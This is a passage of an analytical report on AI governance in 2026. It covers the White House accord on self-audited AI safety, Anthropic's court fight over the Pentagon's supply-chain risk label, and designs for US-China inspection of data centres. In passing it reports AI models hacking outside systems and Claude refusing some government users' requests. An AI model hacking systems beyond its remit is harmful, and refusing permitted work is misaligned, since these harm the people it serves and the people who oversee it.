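The process took little more than a week, whereas the American chemical industry's main association took nine years to move from supporting talks on a weapons ban to a formal policy of working for one. A one-page pledge is much easier to agree on than a treaty with inspectors, so the number of companies explains only part of the difference. Still, the executives were few enough to meet around one table, so they did not need an association to find a common position.

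Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Huang, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed every chapter of the European code, so signing one text did not reliably predict signing the other.

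All five large developers in Epoch AI's compute estimates signed the accord. It covers hardware owners much less well, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which together own about as much AI compute as Google and Meta, did not sign. Their absence matters little for a pledge about model safety, but an agreement to count chips would need them.

### Four promises and no inspector

The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies promised internal safety controls, internal auditors, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord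 "morally binding". The accord sets no deadlines or penalties, gives nobody the power to enforce it, and creates no public inspectorate.

The deadlines came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The White House published the commitments on 3 December in a post on X, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

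| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

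Each company hires its own auditor. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline before its auditor had examined any models. The commitments also remain voluntary.

A company that can choose its auditor may be able to find a lenient one. Suppose there are n qualified auditors, and each has a probability q of being too lenient. The chance that at least one of them is too lenient is

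1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of five auditors independently has a 20 percent chance of being lenient, the chance that at least one is lenient is 67 percent. If an official picked one of the five at random, the chance of a lenient audit would be only 20 percent. A company that chose its own auditor would still have to work out which one was lenient, and an auditor that approved a dangerous model would damage its reputation.

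The auditors in the White House accord work for the companies they examine, and their reports go to a committee of the company's board. Companies also choose their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and regulators can punish auditors who violate them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant cannot choose its inspectors, who work for the OPCW.

### Defenders, critics and the Senate bill

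Trump's advisers and some academics defended the accord. David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom innovation needs. The libertarian Cato Institute was also fairly positive about self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and leading AI companies a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions open.

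Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, was more sceptical and pointed to the recent incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them.

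The critics gained new evidence on the day of the signing, when the *New York Times* reported, according to Basu, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team is useful only if someone with authority listens to it. The board committee could help, since the team's findings could reach it without going through the executives, but the December commitments only ask companies to "aim" for a meeting.

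Even Amodei, who signed, described the accord as only "a start" and said that the way to address the risks was still under discussion.

On the same day, opponents in the Senate stopped a bill to require reviews of AI. The accord may have given them an alternative to cite, but it probably was not decisive, because Trump had already promised that day not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI.

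The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Until that happens, a company loses little by staying out. When Meta refused the European code, it still had to obey the AI Act, but no comparable federal law applied to Microsoft and Amazon when they declined to sign the accord.

### Two limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed in detail.

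In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The company did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

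Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude, so it could not verify compliance with either limit, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon could have agreed to the limits and then broken them without the company necessarily finding out. It still refused, which suggests that it objected to the principle of a supplier setting limits at least as much as to any practical effect.

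Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon's partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods and services for national defence.

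Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, described Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable or alter its models during military operations. Yet the next day, Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract language, saying "we are very close here". This makes the designation look more like a bargaining tool than a response to a real fear of sabotage, and the California court found the message hard to reconcile with the memorandum.

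### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains how the two laws' definitions differ.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
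| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already issued an early ruling for Anthropic on 26 March. In August, Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government had also given Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but found nothing in the law that allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

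The Washington court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in military supply during an armed conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The court would have had more difficulty calling the risk contained if the penalty had affected hundreds of suppliers.

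In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract term and not over the company's support for AI regulation.

The two courts also weighed Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the company could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Washington majority answered that the Pentagon would need newer models, and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. Both points are correct, which leaves the question of whether the Pentagon can find hidden changes by testing a model before using it. It already tests each new Claude model, and Lin noted that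 the government had not explained why these tests were insufficient.

Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Lin's order describes one such case at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

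Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that military planning becomes uncertain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon's supporters can accept this argument without believing that Anthropic would sabotage anything. Such uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not explain why contractors should have to stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work.

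Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law covered deliberate deception, not a company's open enforcement of limits in its contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December with one designation set aside and the other in force.

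### What each side could threaten

Anthropic could refuse the new terms, but it had little other leverage. It could not switch off the models already in use, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns.

The Pentagon's strongest threat was to Anthropic's business with other customers. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Suppose the wider ban put $1 billion at risk and the company thought it had an even chance of defeating the ban in court. Its expected loss would be $500 million, two and a half times the most it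 could earn from the agreement. A threat can therefore put a lot of pressure on a company even if a court might overturn it.

Hegseth's two threats implied opposite views of Anthropic, since the Defense Production Act would have treated it as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger. Lin took this as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. Making both threats still makes sense as a bargaining tactic, because a company has more to fear from compulsion if it is hard to replace and from exclusion if it is easy to replace.

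The Pentagon excluded Anthropic, so it never tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits.

### Did rivals fill the gap?

OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, according to a news article described in Lin's order. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safety protections OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the deal weakened Anthropic's position because the Pentagon could present OpenAI as a replacement almost immediately.

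Replacing the software itself appears to have taken longer. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, by the start of September. In late September, Huamani (2026) wrote in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court's ruling allowed the Pentagon to "continue to remove" Claude from its systems. This suggests the work was unfinished three weeks after the deadline, though the court cases may have caused some of the delay.

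The government still wanted Anthropic's best model. The company announced the model, Mythos, in April and gave several agencies access. According to news reports that Lin cites, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using it within weeks. Anthropic recovered some of its leverage by releasing a model its rivals could not yet match, because the Pentagon could not replace it as easily as an ordinary AI assistant.

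Many outsiders supported Anthropic in court. TechNet and three other technology trade associations filed a joint brief, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed another in a personal capacity. Former judges, retired military officers and Catholic theologians also filed briefs. The docket lists no brief from OpenAI or Google as companies. It shows only one outside brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer.

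Mancur Olson's argument about free-riding fits this case fairly well. If Henderson is right that Anthropic's replacement could face the same demand, other developers would also benefit from a ruling that limited the Pentagon's power. But Anthropic bore most of the cost of seeking that ruling, while OpenAI could win government business in the meantime. Olson expected small groups to cooperate more easily than large ones, but companies in a small group may also gain a lot when a rival is in trouble.

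### When few firms write the terms

The companies agreed to do roughly what they were already prepared to do. None had to give up a product or admit a government inspector, and none gained an advantage over the others by signing. The administration wanted a voluntary agreement quickly, and Zuckerberg had a draft ready. Under those conditions, a few large companies can write most of an agreement themselves, and officials have little reason to resist.

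Anthropic's contract dispute was different because its rivals did not share its position and the Pentagon could buy from them. Anthropic was also an easy target because it was well known. Trump could attack it by name in a post and expect the public to recognize it, which would hardly have worked with Dixie Chemical or any of the smaller firms that objected to the chemical treaty.

The Pentagon's success in finding another supplier is weaker evidence of what would happen if a developer refused inspections. OpenAI can sell the Pentagon a model in Anthropic's place, but inspectors cannot learn what is happening on Anthropic's computers by visiting OpenAI's. Anthropic has about a fifth of the five large developers' compute, so it could block a regime that had to cover 90 percent of that compute. Excluding the company from government contracts would not give anyone access to its training runs.

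The threat of exclusion might still persuade a developer to admit inspectors, especially if it extended to the developer's other customers. A government would need a legal basis for that, and the result could be uncertain, since one ruling went against the Pentagon and the other went in its favor. Anthropic risked the losses over two contract terms it considered essential, so a government could not safely assume that every company would give in.

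Michael, who had described Anthropic as hostile and wrote the memorandum against it in March, is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the meeting that set the December deadlines. By then, Anthropic was promising the task force that it would hire a safety auditor. Anthropic had also signed the accord, but the Pentagon had not withdrawn the designation.

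## How an international inspection agreement for AI would meet the firms

The companies in the White House accord can hire their own auditors. An agreement between the United States and China would bring a rival power's inspectors into the same companies' data centres, which is much harder to accept. Researchers have published several designs for such an agreement since 2025. The designs mostly concern what states could check, and the companies have a different role in each.

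### What the proposals ask of companies

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes verification as an exchange between two states. The "Prover" tries to show that it is complying, and the "Verifier" examines the evidence. For data centres, the report suggests special-purpose verification hardware on site, plus a separate data centre that both states have checked, where software could test confidential information without revealing it. It also assumes that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites, so small data centres would need the hardware too. The company that owns a data centre is in effect inspected but has no role of its own in the exchange.

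Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe in more detail what inspectors would need. They consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months and propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | What it requires | Whose cooperation it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chip designs that both states trust | Chip designers |
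| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Data-centre owners |
| Sensors | Power readings, and trusted computers that repeat part of the work | Owners and developers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Protection and incentives for staff who report violations | Employees |
| Interviews | Access to staff | Employees and their employers |
| National intelligence | Information that states collect themselves | Possibly nobody's |

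The overlap between layers matters for bargaining because a chip designer's refusal would do less damage if network taps could do the same job. But the taps and sensors still need years of development, and Baker and colleagues hope that the companies facing inspection will contribute their expertise by joining voluntary pilot projects and trying to break the proposed systems.

A draft treaty from November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would impose far heavier demands. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An international technical body would first see all the training code and data, though inspectors could not take any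 of it away.

The draft also gives states 120 days to move every cluster with a capacity of more than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities. Each state would submit a register of these chips and update it at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval.

States bear these duties and must impose them on "any entity" in their jurisdiction. The articles on training and chips give companies no procedure for objecting. That may be deliberate, since the treaty's purpose is to stop the main business of frontier developers. For the same reason, those developers would probably fight the treaty much harder than chemical companies fought inspections, because the chemical companies no longer made the weapons that their treaty banned. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

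The latest proposal sounds more accommodating. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and says that workable arrangements will require engagement with public authorities and "industry practitioners". IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* goes further and would put industry representatives in the working groups of the dialogue it proposes.

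Either arrangement could resemble the forum in which chemical associations advised treaty negotiators in Geneva. But the executives who led the American chemical association's work answered to an association of nearly 200 companies, whereas an industry representative who understands AI chips well enough to advise on them may well work for Nvidia.

None of these proposals makes a company a party to the agreement. Governments have barely started talks, so companies have had little to respond to. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, but the United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*.

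### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying a broader and much looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to conclude during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

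The third aim comes closest to inspection. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). An embedded expert could see far more than an inspector who visits twice a year. Much would depend on who paid the expert and whether the company could reject one.

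For now Burnham is asking the companies to cooperate, and has offered them the help of Britain's AI Security Institute in evaluating their models. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind before the announcement, and told the committee that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed. Liam Byrne, the MP who had asked about the companies' attitude, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. A right to inspect is less useful if the company decides what inspectors can publish.

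No developer appears to have publicly accepted or rejected the compact by early December. The closest thing to a response was the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten principles on AI announced on 4 December in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). They grew out of a meeting King Charles held in September, so the companies did not draw them up in reply to Burnham. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. However, Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the principles are voluntary and have no list of signatories or means of enforcement. Agreeing that humans should control AI also commits a company to much less than admitting an inspector would.

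Developers have shown some interest in verification. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the American government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it would benefit from such support. The request did not commit any company to using the tools.

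Governments may be a bigger obstacle to the compact than companies. A White House official said in September that the United States would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. A Politico analysis, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), also mentions warnings from large technology companies and disagreements within the British government.

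Britain has limited power to act alone. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it wants an international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, so it will probably lack such a law to compel developers for some time. It also depends heavily on foreign hardware. Kaye's *Britain must shape AI future* reports that Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, warned in April that Britain could be left at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere.

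### A worked example: inspecting large data centres

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every data centre on their territory with a capacity of more than 10,000 H100 chips. Each side may send inspectors to count the other's chips and to check that nobody has used them for a training run above an agreed size. The time that a run takes is

t = F / (n × r × u)

where F is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations a chip can perform per second (about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for an H100) and u is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. If u is 0.4, then 10,000 chips need about three days for a run of 10²⁴ operations and 29 days for one of 10²⁵. Sixteen chips would need five years for the smaller run.

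A data centre just below the 10,000-chip threshold could exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft within days without appearing in any declaration. Their threshold of 16 chips would close that gap, but a cluster of that size cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so many universities and medium-sized companies could own one. Negotiators would deal mainly with a few very large owners if the threshold were 10,000 chips, but at 16 they might also need something like the chemical associations to speak for the smaller ones.

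Inspectors can compare the chips in a declared building with the owner's register, but they can't use the register to find a building that the owner left out. The chip designer Nvidia could help by supplying its sales records and the chips' serial numbers. If it refused, inspectors would lose one of their best ways to find undeclared sites, though they could still visit the declared ones. The American government could require the records by law, but it would have more trouble making Nvidia's engineers design good security features against the company's will.

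Network taps and power sensors would partly avoid that problem. China might prefer them anyway, since it has little reason to trust data from American chips about American companies. Nvidia's records would also be of limited use in China because they would omit Chinese-designed chips and could not show where smuggled chips had gone. TSMC could supply production figures as a second check. Taiwan could not easily join the treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that it already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

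A data-centre owner can do more damage, because it controls access to the site. Epoch AI's estimates imply that American companies own between 71 and about 95 percent of the world's AI compute. Google therefore has between 26 and 35 percent of the American total, and Meta between 10.5 and 14 percent. If the regime needed 90 percent of American compute, both would be pivotal, whereas Meta was only borderline when the comparison was with the whole world. These figures are rough, partly because American companies also own data centres abroad.

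The government could pass a law that requires owners to admit inspectors, as it did for chemical plants, and seek a warrant if an owner refused. But a month in court would be long enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations on 10,000 chips, so an owner could lose its case and still have kept inspectors out during the run. Sealed sensors would reduce the harm from such a delay if inspectors had installed them beforehand.

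OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so inspectors could count the chips without either company's help. If the agreement covered only the number and location of chips, a refusal by either company would barely weaken the agreement. If it also limited training, inspectors would need code, data or logs from the companies to learn what the chips were doing, because power readings show only roughly how hard the chips have worked. A refusal by OpenAI alone could leave inspectors unable to determine how a tenth or more of the world's AI compute was being used.

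A state could require owners to put inspection terms in every lease and to cut off tenants that broke them. This would be quicker than taking each tenant to court, but a cloud company might have to cut off one of its largest customers. All owners would need the same terms, or the tenant could move to another owner. It might also move to a country outside the agreement.

Either government could refuse an inspection on a company's behalf or to protect its own secrets. The American president can already refuse chemical inspections on national security grounds. A similar power would do more damage to an AI agreement, because military and intelligence agencies may use the same data centres as commercial customers. No domestic court could help the other government, which could only complain, refuse inspections in return or leave the agreement.

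Scher and colleagues' draft may make this problem worse. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections by consensus, so each government could apparently block an inspection of its own companies. No single government has such a veto under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors turned away from a data centre might not know whether the company or the government had refused them, although an American company that resisted would be more likely to leave a public court record.

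### Exemptions to look for in a draft

An exemption written for one AI company probably would not name it. Four kinds of such exemptions seem especially likely where a few companies own most of the capacity.

| Exemption | How it might appear in a draft | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient threshold | Inspections start at an unusual number of chips or operations | One company owns most of the sites just below the number |
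| Site-specific terms | An annex gives one site longer notice or fewer visits | Similar sites have stricter terms, with no technical reason for the difference |
| Government work | The rules exclude facilities "used for national security" | A small government contract exempts a whole building, or the owner certifies its own exemption |
| Company's own security tools | Owners may use "equivalent" monitoring software | Only one product fits the description, or inspectors can't test it themselves |

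Exemptions and terms that suit particular firms can have an honest purpose. Enrichment plants needed tailored terms because their equipment differed, and existing monitoring software such as Nvidia's may be the quickest way to start checking where chips are. An exemption's wording alone may therefore not show whether it is a favour.

Calculating who benefits from an exemption is useful. Suppose that raising the threshold from 10,000 to 20,000 chips would exempt 12 data centres with 180,000 chips, and that one company owns 144,000 of them. That company would get 80 percent of the relief, even though the rule seems to apply to everyone. This doesn't prove that the company asked for the change. The chemical treaty's exemption for fonofos probably gave one company close to 100 percent of the relief, but there is no evidence of lobbying.

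Activity-based exemptions deserve the same check. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body exempt work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, subject to an American or Chinese veto. Few companies train large self-driving models, so exempting that work might mainly benefit one or two of them. Because each government holds a veto, the two could also make a trade in which each accepts an exemption for the other's favourite company.

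Annexes may be the easiest place to hide such terms. The draft treaty leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and the details of monitoring to annexes, where a slight change in wording could exempt a whole product line. Few outsiders could follow the discussion, and many of them would work for the affected companies.

### Remedies, tested and untested

Governments have used most of the possible remedies before, but rarely on companies as large as these.

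| Remedy | Closest precedent | What is still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Rules defined by function | Chemical thresholds based on substance and quantity | Whether such rules stay neutral when very few firms perform the function |
| Equal-treatment clause | A similar inspection approach at all inspected centrifuge plants | A binding clause that a company could invoke against a rival's special terms |
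| Published facility terms | The EU's public list of who signed which chapter of its code | Publishing the inspection terms for each data centre |
| Legal compulsion | American laws that carried out the chemical weapons and ozone treaties | Making a frontier developer explain its code to foreign inspectors |
| Procurement and export conditions | Limits on chemical trade with non-members; the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Export licences in return for accepting inspection |
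| Independent technical capacity | Inspectorates' own instruments, often tested at operators' plants | Devices that both states trust in a large AI data centre |

Legal compulsion has the strongest precedent. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law on chemical weapons and Congress's amendments to the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. They also suggest that the American government could take over AI chips by eminent domain, which would require it to pay the owners. At the 2025 price in their paper, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. A right of entry would cost far less and would be enough for inspections, so seizure makes more sense as a threat or a last resort.

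Equal treatment is harder to judge. Trade agreements have long used most-favoured-nation clauses, under which a concession to one country goes to the others as well. An AI agreement could likewise extend any concession for one data centre to all similar ones. If a site with 2 percent of a country's compute asked for longer notice of inspections, negotiators would then have to consider the effect of granting it at sites with most of that compute. But the clause would also give Google a reason to support a Microsoft request for an exemption, which it might otherwise have opposed.

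An equal-treatment clause would work only if companies could find out what terms their rivals had. A government could publish each site's notice period, number of visits and exemptions while keeping its layout secret. Publishing the terms seems worth trying even without the clause, since rivals are well placed to notice special treatment and have the money to contest it.

Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, they might replace some broad export bans with narrower limits, and chip companies could earn more. That could give companies such as Nvidia a reason to help build the checks. This bargain would be harder to offer now because Congress is close to tightening the export rules.

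Independent testing of verification methods is the least developed remedy but may be the most useful. Without it, officials who can't tell whether a check is feasible have to rely on the word of Nvidia or its trade association. Amodo is testing network taps and a system that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a separate testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods, controls the test plan and publishes the failures. These trials are small compared with a site of 10,000 chips, and a state that used only one verification supplier would become dependent on that firm too.

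Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Much of that work can begin before a treaty exists. If governments wait until negotiations begin, they will probably have to borrow engineers, test sites and perhaps monitoring software from the companies they want to inspect.
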